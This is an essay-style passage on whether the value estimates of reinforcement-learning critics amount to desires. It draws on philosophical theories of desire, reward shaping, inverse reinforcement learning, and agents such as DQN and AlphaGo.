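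Arpaly and Schroeder considered placing desires in the expected-reward stream but decided against it. "Predictions are true or false", they write in a passage that Pober quotes, whereas desires are neither. If it rains, wanting sunshine wasn't a mistake in the way that predicting it was. The received-reward stream can't be mistaken in that way either, because its response is what makes something a reward.

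For them, a critic would hold at most predictions of how far the agent will get what it wants. The estimate of 9 for state A would be like a hungry person's expectation that lunch is two steps away, which may be accurate and useful but is distinct from the person's desire for lunch.

### Pober's revision

On Pober's theory, to desire P is to expect, through the expected-reward stream, that P will be rewarding. Believing that P will be rewarding isn't enough. A standing desire for P is the reward system's readiness to produce a learning signal in response to a cue for P.

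He illustrates this with monkeys that learned to get apple juice by pressing a lever when a light blinked. The learning signal shifted from the juice to the light, just as it shifted from the cheese to the sound in de Font-Reaulx's mouse example. On this theory, a monkey wants juice if its reward system responds in this way to signs of juice.

The monkey still wants the juice and not the light. So in the worked example, an agent with Pober-style desires would want to reach the goal. It would not want to be in A or B for their own sake, even though its critic assigns them values of 9 and 10, because those estimates would be part of its desire for the goal. On Pober's theory, desires lie in the part of the agent that corresponds to the critic, but a high value estimate for a state is not always a desire for that state.

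It is less clear that an ordinary critic can have desires in Pober's sense, which requires a real association in the brain between the cue and the thing it predicts. A critic that outputs 10 for B may have learned only how much reward to expect next. It would output the same 10 if a different goal with the same reward lay one step ahead. For the estimate to be part of a desire for this particular goal, some other part of the agent would probably have to connect B with the goal.

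### Frog legs and a candy bar

Pober introduces his theory with two stories. Marge has never eaten frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. At a dinner party she tries them to avoid upsetting the host, loves the taste, and orders them on later occasions. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet.

Suppose that 8 is the reward for something delicious and 0 is the reward for something that isn't. The two theories then give opposite answers about what each person wanted before the first bite:

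| | Expected reward | Received reward | Error | Arpaly and Schroeder | Pober |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marge, frog legs | 0 | 8 | +8 | Wanted them | Did not want them |
| Homer, Milky Way | 8 | 0 | −8 | Did not want it | Wanted it |

Pober's answers are closer to what people ordinarily say. A friend who knew Marge's tastes might have said that she would love frog legs if she tried them, but not that she already wanted some.

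Pober acknowledges that Arpaly and Schroeder have a reply. Marge may have wanted things that taste like chicken all along, without knowing that frog legs were among them. Homer may have wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the candy bar would provide it. This reply implies that people can be ignorant of their own desires, which Schroeder accepts. Pober finds this strained but not fatal to their theory, and he says that his own theory doesn't depend on the stories.

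This is fortunate, because neither story fits Pober's definition perfectly. He describes Marge's low expectations as a belief, but his theory is about expectations in the reward system. The two can differ, as when someone believes a dish will be horrible but their mouth waters at the smell. Homer's watering mouth is a better sign of what the reward system expects. But Pober defines the standing desire for P as a response to cues for things that are directly rewarding, and the Milky Way bar no longer is. Homer therefore wants the bar only if the expectation is enough by itself for a desire.

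The disagreement is also temporary. After one good meal, Marge's reward system predicts some reward from frog legs, and both theories imply that she wants them. After enough disappointing bars, Homer's expectation will fall, and both will imply that he doesn't want another. The theories conflict about what someone wants only when predicted and actual rewards differ. If an agent's critic were accurate, the theories would differ only about which part of the agent contains the desire.

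### The argument from timing

Pober's main argument is about the order in which things happen:

1. Desires are states of the reward system. Arpaly and Schroeder agree.
2. The most typical effect of a desire is that someone tries to get what they want.
3. Trying to get something comes before getting it.
4. The received-reward stream responds to a thing only when the organism has it. The expected-reward stream responds as soon as a cue appears.
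5. So occurrent desires, which are active while someone is trying, must be activity in the expected-reward stream.
6. A standing desire becomes active as an occurrent desire, just as a bulb lights up.
7. So standing desires are states of the expected-reward stream as well.

A defender of the original theory could reject step 5. A reward can affect an action without being present at the time, because earlier rewards have trained the expectations that now guide the action. In the worked example, if the goal had never brought a reward, the critic would not rate A at 9, and an agent guided by the critic's estimates would have no reason to advance. Arpaly and Schroeder also deny that a desire must be constituted by its familiar effects. Pober objects that their theory places desire one step away from the states that motivate people.

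If we accept that complaint, Pober's reasoning implies that desires are in the critic only when the agent consults its critic before acting, as Byrnes's model-based agent does. In a trained PPO agent, the state that motivates action would be in the policy.

### Can a prediction be a desire?

Pober still has to answer the objection that desires, unlike predictions, cannot be true or false. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Bence Nanay between what a mental state represents and what its owner does with it. Suppose someone believes that tomorrow will be sunny and also wants it to be. The belief and the desire have the same content, and tomorrow's weather will either match it or not. But the person should respond to a mismatch differently in each case. If the morning is grey, they should give up the belief, while the desire would give them a reason to switch on a weather-controlling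 machine if they had one.

This reply works against the claim that no prediction could be a desire, but the same test gives a mixed result for a critic. When a critic's estimate is wrong, TD learning corrects the estimate, which is how people ought to treat their beliefs. The same error also changes the policy so that the agent gets more reward, which is closer to how people treat their desires.

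Some philosophers would say that neither stream is enough. *What desires are, and are not* (2017), a critique of Arpaly and Schroeder published seven years before Pober's paper, defends a cluster theory. On this theory, a state that meets all of a list of criteria is a clear case of desire, but no single criterion is necessary or sufficient. Learning would then be one sign of desire among several. No one seems to have published a reply to Pober, so it isn't known how Arpaly and Schroeder would answer the argument from timing.

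### Who is to blame for an addict's actions?

The choice between the two theories matters in practice for addiction. Arpaly and Schroeder believe that people deserve blame for actions that come from their intrinsic desires, when those desires show ill will or indifference to what is right. In one of their examples, which Holton retells, two parents each leave small children in a freezing car overnight, one to take cocaine and the other to watch a football match. Most people would condemn both but would probably judge the cocaine user a little less harshly.

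This is awkward for a theory that connects blame with desire, because the cocaine user seems to want the drug extremely badly. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that the desire is weaker than it looks. Pober uses the two streams to describe findings by the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson. On this account, addiction makes the expected-reward stream overestimate how much reward the drug will bring. Normally, getting less reward than expected would lower the estimate, but addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine signal directly. If each dose produces a positive signal regardless of the expected reward, the estimate will keep rising.

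Suppose the drug brings a reward of 10, but the addict's reward system predicts 30. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, the intrinsic desire accounts for only 10 of the 30 units of motivation. The other 20 come from the faulty prediction, and the addict is not to blame for those. Their theory allows this because it measures a desire's strength by its effect on learning, not by how strongly it motivates action.

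Pober identifies the desire with the expectation of 30, so on his view the addict really does want the drug that much, and this excuse fails. He leaves open whether addicts have other excuses.

Holton reached a similar conclusion about the excuse ten years earlier, without any theory of two streams. He argues that a craving is what a strong desire feels like when unsatisfied, so we have no reason to think the desire is weaker than the craving. Arpaly and Schroeder also suggest that addicts act largely from habit. Holton answers that people can usually overcome a habit such as a tic once they notice it, which is not true of addiction, and that cruelty doesn't become more excusable when it becomes habitual. He thinks addicts may deserve some leniency because the desire is strong enough to overwhelm their self-control, an explanation Pober could also accept.

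Arpaly and Schroeder offer a way to say that addicts value heroin less than their behaviour suggests, but anyone who thinks values lie in the critic would have to give up that view to use it. It is also only a partial answer, because on their theory addicts still have some intrinsic desire for the drug.

### A program that balances a pole

A theory based on learning makes it easier for machines to count as having desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that on Schroeder's theory, a creature could want sunny days just by representing them and learning from them in the right way, even if it didn't feel glad when the sun came out and couldn't do anything about the weather. Many people find this hard to accept, but Tan counts it as an advantage, since a computer program might represent and learn even if it feels nothing.

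Tan's example is an actor-critic program that plays CartPole, a standard test for reinforcement learning. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the program moves the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. In Tan's simplified version, the critic gives each of the two moves an estimated reward, V, and the actor favours the move with the higher estimate. The program then receives the actual reward, r, and uses the difference, δ = r − V, to correct the estimate.

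Schroeder's definition requires an agent to represent the things it wants. To argue that the program represents anything at all, Tan uses a theory from the philosopher Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). On this theory, internal states have content because of the part they play in a task that the system performs. There are three conditions:

- **The system produces some outcome robustly, across a range of circumstances.** The trained program keeps the pole up whether it tips left or right. A program that always moved the cart to the right would fail as soon as the pole tipped left.
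- **A stabilising process, such as natural selection or learning from feedback, explains why it does so.** The program learned to balance the pole by correcting its estimates.
- **The system has internal states that carry information about relevant conditions, and it exploits that information.** A state carries information about a condition if it makes the condition more or less probable than it would otherwise be. Tan argues that δ carries information about the gap between actual and expected reward, and that the program improves by using it.

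Tan concludes that V represents the average payoff of a move and that the program represents r as a reward. The main reason is that a higher r makes δ more positive, which makes the program more likely to repeat the move. If the subtraction were reversed, to V − r, the program would learn to favour moves that turned out worse than expected. Following Schroeder, Tan connects the program's desires with r, not with the critic's estimate.

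One problem with this argument is that the standard TD error also contains the discounted estimate for the next state, which has a plus sign like r. In the usual version of CartPole, the program gets +1 for every step until the pole falls. With γ = 0.9, a critic that predicts the pole will never fall gives an estimate of 10. After a good move, δ = 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. After a bad move that leaves the pole leaning steeply, the next estimate might be 2, so δ = 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 10 = −7.2. The reward is 1 in both cases, so only the critic's estimate distinguishes the bad move from the good one. To connect the program's desires with r alone, Tan would need something like Schroeder's condition that a reward must not depend on its links with other things.

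The other problem is that the argument doesn't identify anything that the program wants. The program calculates δ from r and V, so δ naturally carries information about the difference between them. But Shea's theory is about information on conditions in the world, such as the angle of the pole. The program receives that angle as an input and uses it to choose moves. Tan needs to show that the program also uses this representation of the pole to produce rewards, and in most reinforcement learning rewards don't arise that way.

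### Rewards from outside the agent

In CartPole, a separate piece of code checks the angle of the pole and sends the reward to the agent. If a bug made this code send +1 after the pole had fallen, the agent would still learn from it. The agent's own representation of an upright pole plays no part in producing the reward, but it does help produce the critic's estimate, which the agent computes from the angle and other inputs. So if we take Schroeder's definition literally and look for the agent's own representations that drive its learning, we find them in the critic. But the critic's estimates depend on later rewards, so they don't meet his condition for intrinsic desires either.

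One solution is to count more of the system as part of the agent. Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021) describes a suggestion by Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, that a reinforcement-learning agent corresponds to a small agent inside an animal's mind and not to the whole animal. An animal has to produce its own rewards, as Haas also points out, so its proper counterpart would be the program together with the code that computes the reward. That larger system does represent the pole's angle and use it to drive learning, so on Schroeder's theory it might want the pole to stay upright.

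However, engineers usually take this larger system apart when training ends, often keeping only the policy and leaving out the reward code and the rule that updates the network. The policy can still balance the pole, but representations of the pole no longer produce a learning signal. On the original reward theory, the program now wants nothing. It would resemble a man in one of Tan's examples who leaves the refrigerator door open out of habit, though he doesn't want it open.

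A sleeping person keeps all of their standing desires, but their brain also keeps the connections that will produce learning signals when they wake up. A saved program with its reward code and learning rule intact, ready for more training, would be a better match for the sleeper than the trained program is.

Pober's theory has nearly the same problem. If engineers kept the critic running after training, it would still predict reward, so it might meet his requirement that a desire be a kind of expectation. But he also identifies the standing desire with a readiness to produce learning signals, and a critic in a program that no longer learns lacks that readiness.

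### Are rewards more fundamental?

People do not stop learning from reward. Butlin considers which human values an AI system should learn and promote, and human reward functions are one candidate. He describes a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain things as good or bad for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact have positive values, while injury and illness have negative ones. People have to learn to value ice cream, books, sports and particular friends. The reward function therefore describes a person's "most fundamental values", in the sense that the person learns all their other values from it.

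Butlin includes the word "innate" because learned values also influence later learning, just as the estimate for B changes the estimate for A. Schroeder's theory is more flexible because it allows people to acquire new intrinsic desires. A new fan of the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, may come to want the team to win for its own sake. If the team's victories would keep driving the fan's learning without any other reward, they have become rewards themselves. An agent with a fixed reward function can't acquire new rewards through experience, so anything like a fan's attachment would have to be in its critic or its policy.

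Butlin also doubts that people have reward functions in the required sense. The brain seems to use more than one system to learn values, and if these systems respond to different rewards, no single function describes what a person fundamentally values. He lists learned estimates of actions and outcomes as another way in which people treat things as valuable, so he doesn't claim that values are found only in the reward function. Whether a value is fundamental, in his sense, depends on where it comes from. Most people asked to list what they value would name particular friends well before food, even though they had to learn to value their friends.

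## Does a value estimate say what an agent wants or what it predicts?

If Pober is right that desires lie in something like the critic, we still might not be able to tell what an agent wants from its critic's output, because a value estimate depends on much besides the agent's aims. This problem would remain even if the critic's output always equalled the true expected return.

### One number, several explanations

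In the worked example, an agent that always advances has V(A) = 9 and V(B) = 10. Imagine that an engineer examines a similar agent and finds a perfect critic that outputs 8.18 for A and 10 for B. Any of these could explain the lower number for A:

- The agent waits half the time in A. Then V(A) = ½ × 9 + ½ × 0.9 × V(A), which gives about 8.18.
- The agent always tries to advance, but the floor in A is slippery and half of its attempts leave it where it was. The equation is the same as before.
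- The agent always advances, but its discount factor is 0.818, so V(A) = 0.818 × 10.
- Advancing from A costs the agent 0.82, so V(A) = −0.82 + 9.

The reward function differs from the original only if moving forward is penalized. A lower discount factor might also count as part of what the agent cares about, if we treat it as a kind of impatience. But a slippery floor is a fact about the world, and it lowers the value estimate just as much.

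This mixture is useful for making decisions, because a state from which the agent will probably never reach the prize should get a low estimate, however good the prize is. But to find out what the agent wants, we have to separate how good the prize is from how likely the agent is to reach it.

### Working backward to the reward

A complete table of Q-values contains more information than V. If the Q-values belong to the best possible policy, rearranging the Bellman equation gives the reward for each action. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) uses this formula, which for a task with a finite number of states is:

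R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and the last term is the Q-value of the best action in each. The formula recovers the original rewards: 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for advancing from A, 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 for waiting in A, and 10 − 0 = 10 for advancing from B, which ends the episode.

But the formula includes p, the probability that an action leads to a given state, and the Q-table doesn't contain those probabilities. If an observer mixed up the two controls in A, they would think that advancing kept the agent in A, and calculate its reward as 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9. They would think that waiting led to B, and calculate its reward as 8.1 − 0.9 × 10 = −0.9. The observer would conclude that the agent likes one control and dislikes the other, when neither brings any reward.

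Assuming the wrong discount factor or policy causes similar errors. If the observer assumes γ = 0.8, advancing from A appears to bring a reward of 1. If the agent waits half the time in A but the observer assumes that it always takes the best action, waiting appears to bring a reward of about −0.74. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that for a given policy, discount factor and set of transition probabilities, each table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one table of rewards. An observer therefore needs all three to work out the rewards from the Q-values.

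An observer who knows the rewards can also work in the other direction and use Q-values to learn about the world. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) explains that if each action has only one possible result, the next state's value is (Q(s, a) − r) / γ. Advancing from A has a Q-value of 9 and a reward of 0, so it must lead to a state with a value of 10, which is B. If another state, C, were also one step from the goal, the observer couldn't tell whether advancing led to B or C, because both would have a value of 10.

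Training an agent on several goals can solve this problem, because two states that are equally far from one goal will often be at different distances from another. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) developed a method that starts with a guess about how the world works and adjusts the guess until it fits the agent's Q-values and rewards. They tested it on agents in a grid of four connected rooms. When moves were predictable, one goal was enough to recover the layout almost perfectly. It took four goals when wind could blow the agent off course and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

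They also applied the method to a simulated robot arm that had learned only to reach certain positions. Policies trained entirely inside the recovered model could make the arm reach target speeds almost as well as possible. In a task with a car on a hill, the method recovered nearly the same model of the world from agents trained to reach positions as from agents trained to reach speeds, so their critics contained much the same facts. These results are good evidence that Q-values carry information about the world, and Letcher and colleagues informally call them the agent's "beliefs" about the value of states and actions. But the method needs the reward functions as an input, so it can't recover facts and goals at the same time.

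Even an observer who knows exactly how the world works can't learn everything about the reward. In the example, the recovered reward of 10 might be for arriving at the goal or for pressing the "advance" control in B. The two always go together in the original task, so the Q-values are the same either way. If an engineer swaps the controls in B and lets the agent learn again, an agent rewarded for arriving will learn to press "wait", while an agent rewarded for pressing "advance" will keep pressing it and never leave B.

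*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. If an environment changes so that some actions have different results, a reward function that fits the old Q-values perfectly could give those actions any average reward in the new environment. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on where an action leads, as the reward for reaching a goal does.

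### A critic that outputs 0 everywhere

Engineers often add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retell a case from 1998 in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

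In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of shaping is safe. The engineer chooses a potential, Φ (phi), which is any function that assigns a number to each state and assigns 0 to the end of an episode. Each step from s to s′ then brings an extra reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The cyclist would gain reward by riding toward the goal but lose as much by riding back, so riding in circles would bring no net reward. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with the extra rewards if and only if it is optimal without them.

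In the example, an agent that advances from A to B and then to the goal collects extra rewards that add up to (0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + 0.9 × (0 − Φ(B)). The Φ(B) terms cancel, leaving −Φ(A). The same cancellation happens on any route, so the extra rewards from any starting state total minus that state's potential. Shaping therefore lowers V(s) and the Q-value of every action in s by Φ(s). Klassen notes that this is true for any policy, not only the best one.

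Now let the potential be the original value function, so that Φ(A) = 9 and Φ(B) = 10:

| State and action | Original reward | Extra reward | New reward | Original Q | New Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, advance | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| A, wait | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 | −0.9 | 8.1 | −0.9 |
| B, advance | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| B, wait | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | −1 | 9 | −1 |

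Waiting now gives a reward of -0.9 in A and -1 in B, and advancing gives 0, even at the goal. The best policy is still to advance every time, which yields a return of 0 from either state, so a perfect critic outputs 0 for both. We can't take these estimates as a measure of how much the agent cares, because it heads for the goal exactly as before.

Engineers try to do something close to this in practice, since a critic that only has to output 0 has very little to learn. Ng, Harada and Russell tested shaping on a grid where each step gave a reward of −1 and a move went in the intended direction at least 80 per cent of the time. They guessed the value of each square by dividing its distance from the goal by 0.8 and making the result negative, so a square eight moves away got a potential of −10. The better such a guess is, the closer the correct value estimates with shaping are to 0.

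Other potentials can reverse the order of the estimates. If Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 20, a perfect critic outputs 9 for A and −10 for B. The agent still leaves A for B, because that step now brings an extra reward of 18.

The level of an estimate is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will choose. The choice depends on the differences between the estimates for the actions available in the same state. Advancing from A is 0.9 better than waiting under the original rewards and under both shaped versions. Wiewiora (2003) states in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that nearly all policies in reinforcement learning use only these differences.

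Wiewiora also showed that such agents can be indistinguishable throughout training. One learner receives shaped rewards and starts with every Q-value at 0. The other receives the original rewards and starts with each Q-value at the potential of its state. If both begin by waiting in A, with the potentials from the table, the first learner's error is −0.9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = −0.9 and the second's is 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9. Given the same experiences, the two make the same corrections at every step and have the same probability of taking each action, although their reward functions and estimates differ.

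If an agent always takes the best action, you can't even tell from its behaviour how large the differences are. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to pick any value function and adjust the rewards so that the same actions remain best. For instance, if the value function is 0 everywhere, waiting could be worse than advancing by 0.001 or by 1,000, and the agent would always advance. The size of the difference affects behaviour when an agent sometimes chooses worse actions, and does so more often when they are only slightly worse. Under one common formula for such choices, with its sensitivity set to 1, the agent would wait about 29 per cent of the time in A and 27 per cent in B. Shaping would not change either figure.

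These results complicate Byrnes's hope of learning what an agent wants by bringing "human flourishing" to its attention and reading the score. Engineers would have to compare that score with the scores of the alternatives the agent was considering, because the score alone, whether 0 or 100, would not show whether the agent cared about human flourishing.

Shaping changes an agent's rewards and value estimates but needn't change anything else about it. A defender of the critic could say that it also changes what the agent values, because the original agent wants to reach the goal while the shaped agent merely dislikes delay. Similarly, one person may go to a party because they love parties and another because they can't stand an empty flat. That difference seems real even if the two people always make the same choices, but they also differ in how they feel and what they think about, and the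 two agents needn't. Moving the agents to new mazes and letting them learn again wouldn't reveal a difference either, because shaping preserves the best policies in any environment. Under certain conditions, it is the only kind of added reward that always does so, a result that *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) strengthened.

### Ends and means

The critic's highest output in the original example is 10, for state B, where the agent gets no reward until it leaves for the goal. A different agent might get a reward of 1 for every step it waits in B and nothing for reaching the goal. Its best policy is to advance to B and stay there forever. An endless series of 1s is worth 10 at γ = 0.9, so V(B) = 10 and V(A) = 9. The two agents have exactly the same value function, although B is only a means to the goal for the original agent and an end in itself for the new one.

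The two agents' Q-values differ. In B, the original agent's are 10 for advancing and 9 for waiting, while the new agent's are 0 and 10. So a critic that estimates Q can help an observer separate ends from means where one that estimates V cannot, provided the observer also knows where the actions lead.

Confusing value with reward can cause trouble when engineers learn a reward function from people's choices. Someone choosing between two cars may consider how well each will age, so the choice reflects expected future benefits as well as immediate ones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a standard way of learning from such choices can produce a reward function that expresses value instead of reward, which can lead to severe misalignment. In the example, an engineer who saw that the original agent preferred B to A might reward a new agent for every step it spent in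 B. The new agent would then stay in B and never reach the goal.

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a similar criticism of attempts to teach AI systems human values. Researchers often represent a person by a single function that scores outcomes, but according to the paper, AI systems will also need to represent why people value an outcome. A critic's 10 for B also leaves out why B is valued.

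### Can a desire be mistaken?

If a critic outputs 9 for A when the expected return is 8.18, the estimate is wrong. Arpaly and Schroeder would take this as a sign that the estimate isn't a desire. For Pober, whether it is a desire depends on what the agent does with it.

Suppose a chess commentary program contains an exact copy of the critic that White's program uses. Both copies give the same estimate for every position, but the commentary program predicts that White will win without trying to bring it about. So if White's critic contains a desire, this must be because of how it is connected to the rest of White's program.

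One could also reply that many ordinary desires depend on beliefs. Someone who wants to catch a bus because it goes to the beach will stop wanting to catch it if they learn that it goes somewhere else. The desire responds to facts much as an estimate does, but it is still a desire. This reply works well for means, such as catching the bus, but less well for ends, because the person still wants to go to the beach.

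A bolder reply is that an estimate can be both a belief and a desire. In an agent that chooses directly from its Q-values, raising the estimate for waiting above the estimate for advancing would make the agent wait. This shows that the estimate guides action, as a desire does, but a belief about how to get something can also guide action. If we convinced a person who wanted a prize that waiting was the way to win it, the person would wait too, and only their beliefs would have changed.

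### Reward as evidence

De Font-Reaulx defends evidentialism, a theory on which value estimates can be mistaken and still motivate action. The theory starts from the fact that reward in a standard reinforcement-learning agent both corrects the agent's estimates and is what the agent tries to maximise. De Font-Reaulx doubts that anything in people does both.

Inborn responses to food, sex and injury are simple enough to be used for correcting value estimates. But if people were ultimately trying to maximise those responses, science and love would only be ways of getting more of them, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produced them.

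Another option is that reward comes from getting closer to goals that people have acquired. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, propose that people have target levels for things like financial stability and moral worth, as well as for food and water. A reward is a reduction in the distance from a target. A person who is three units short of their target for water gets a reward of 2 from drinking two units, but would get nothing from the same drink after reaching the target. This explains why the same thing can be rewarding on one occasion and not on another. De Font-Reaulx objects that people presumably acquire new goals by learning, and that such learning needs something to aim at from the start.

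According to evidentialism, the mind aims at a quantity that de Font-Reaulx calls basic value, and reward signals are evidence about how much of it there is. Reward signals correct value estimates in the way that light on the retina helps the brain estimate how far away an object is. The brain's estimate is about the distance, not the light, and value estimates are likewise about basic value, not the reward signals.

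In the mathematical version, a hidden parameter determines the basic value of each step, and the agent observes only a signal. If the signals are right on average, ordinary TD learning is enough to reach the correct estimates in a task small enough for a table. Suppose reaching the goal has a basic value of 10 and the signals vary around it, such as 8, 12, 9 and 11. The estimate for B will settle near 10. If the signals are 5 too high on average, it will settle near 15, and the critic will predict the signals well but be wrong about basic value. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent for whom healthy eating has basic value but whose signals respond to sugar.

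The TD update has the same form in the standard theory and in evidentialism, so we can't tell from an ordinary critic whether reward is what the agent wants or only evidence of what it wants. The difference would appear in an agent that could correct its estimates by means other than the TD update. For instance, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, without having to eat it. A simple TD learner would struggle with this, as it would with the rats' sudden desire for salt.

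An online commenter, paul dfr, suggests another difference. An agent unsure whether its rewards were accurate would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it might later learn that it had been wrong about what was valuable.

It is less clear what would make an estimate of basic value correct. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who tries to achieve as much holiness as possible. We can explain what Kurt does even if nothing in the world is holy. Basic value is therefore defined by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation. Whether anything in the world makes the estimates accurate is a separate question. Until someone answers it, the analogy with sight is incomplete, because sight estimates distances that really exist.

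Evidentialism also implies that nothing is purely an end or purely a means, because every motivational state tracks the same quantity. It would then be unsurprising that a critic doesn't separate ends from means. But parents who want their children to flourish would probably say they want exactly that, rather than as much basic value as possible. De Font-Reaulx raises a similar objection to theories that treat love as a way of getting reward signals.

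### Options the critic never scores

A critic can score only the options that an agent distinguishes. Aronowitz argues that some of people's values lie in how they divide up their options. In her main example, Masha is an atheist but still plans lunch around meat and dairy. Aronowitz criticises a simple theory of value for leaving this out. On that theory, a person's rewards represent what they value for its own sake, and their Q-values represent what they value as a means.

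Another of her characters, Hamza, always chooses the option he thinks will help birds most. When he buys windows, he compares single-pane with double-pane ones. He knows that a visible coating makes windows much safer for birds, but he doesn't think to compare coated windows with uncoated ones.

Suppose visibly coated windows score 9 for bird safety and all others score 3, and that half of the double-pane windows are coated but only a third of the single-pane ones. Double-pane windows then average 6 and single-pane ones 5. A perfect critic would give Hamza those two estimates, and he would choose double-pane. If he had compared coated windows with uncoated ones, he would have chosen a coated one and got a 9.

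On the simple theory, Hamza cares about birds as much as his rewards indicate and merely plans badly. If he regularly fails to divide up his options in ways that matter to birds, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent. On the simple theory, he should change how he divides up his options, while on her view he could either do that or come to care less about birds. Similarly, Masha could stop thinking in terms of meat and dairy or return to some of her old values.

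Aronowitz also imagines Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but plans so often with his bird-loving brother that he picks up his brother's way of dividing up options. She thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure others will find that intuitive.

A defender of the simple theory could reply that these divisions reflect a person's values without being part of them. Aronowitz accepts this for the maze-navigating machine but not for people, whose divisions have sources other than reward. In a 2018 experiment she cites, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which is also when French tends to use a new verb. Old divisions may also last because reorganising existing memories around new divisions would take a lot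 of effort.

The experiment supports Aronowitz's claim about where the divisions come from. It gives much less support to the claim that the divisions are values, because a French speaker who presses a key when someone turns toward the stairs doesn't seem to care more about turning. Masha's case is more persuasive, but she is imaginary, and Aronowitz hasn't found any study of whether people's past values survive in how they divide up their options now.

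Hamza's case shows a limit of critics even if he is just making a mistake. His estimates of 6 and 5 are both correct, and no one could tell from either of them that he forgot about the coating.

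## How does a critic's estimate affect what the agent does?

On views like Byrnes's and Pober's, an agent's values can lie in its critic only if the critic's estimates affect what the agent does. Four common designs differ in how the estimates affect behaviour and in whether the agent still uses its critic after training.

### Taking the action with the highest estimate

A Q-learning agent takes the action with the highest Q estimate rather than following a separate policy, so a change in the estimates can directly change what it does.

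A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that produces these estimates. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQNs on seven Atari games. The network receives the last four frames and outputs one number, called a Q-value, for each valid action. The agent takes the action with the largest Q-value, except when it acts at random to explore. During training it acted at random all the time at first, and 10 per cent of the time after the first million frames. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still gives the same basic rule, using the example of a game with six actions, for which the network returns six Q-values.

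A DQN's preferences can differ from what its designers wanted even if its estimates are accurate. Because scores vary widely between Atari games, Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. The critic learned to predict how often the agent would score, not how many points it would get. An agent trained this way has no reason to prefer a target worth 200 points to one worth 10.

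### Scoring positions during a search

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe its two main parts. A policy network suggests moves, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. To choose a move, AlphaGo simulates many possible continuations:

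1. It follows a line of play, favouring moves that have a high average score so far. Moves that the policy network considers likely get a bonus, which shrinks as AlphaGo tries them more often.
2. When it reaches a position at the edge of what it has explored, it gets an estimate from the value network. It also plays a very fast game from there to the end and notes the result.
3. It averages the two numbers. If the value network gives 0.6 and the fast game ends in a loss, the position scores ½ × 0.6 + ½ × (−1) = −0.2.
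4. It adds this score to the running average of every move that led to the position.
5. When time runs out, it plays the move that it tried most often.

A high value estimate therefore makes AlphaGo more likely to play the moves that lead to that position. The value network was accurate enough that a version without the fast games still outperformed every other Go program. The version that used both won at least 95 per cent of its games against the other versions. But AlphaGo could have played fairly well without a value network. A policy network that chose moves without search won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time.

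AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its single network, which has a policy head and a value head. AlphaZero did not use the fast games that AlphaGo had used to help evaluate positions. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second, against 70 million for the leading program Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games.

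AlphaZero's value head also affects its policy head. Training adjusts the value head to predict game results and the policy head to match the moves the search favoured. If the value head overrated positions with an exposed king, the search would visit those positions too often, and the policy head would learn to suggest moves that led to them. Some of that preference would remain even if an engineer later removed the value head and let the policy head play alone.

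### Training a policy to climb the critic's estimates

A DQN has to compare every available action, which is impractical for a robot whose joints can move to any angle. Soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, describe, solves this problem with a separate policy. The critic estimates Q, and training moves the probability of each action toward a target that rises with its estimate:

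Target probability of action a ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / α)

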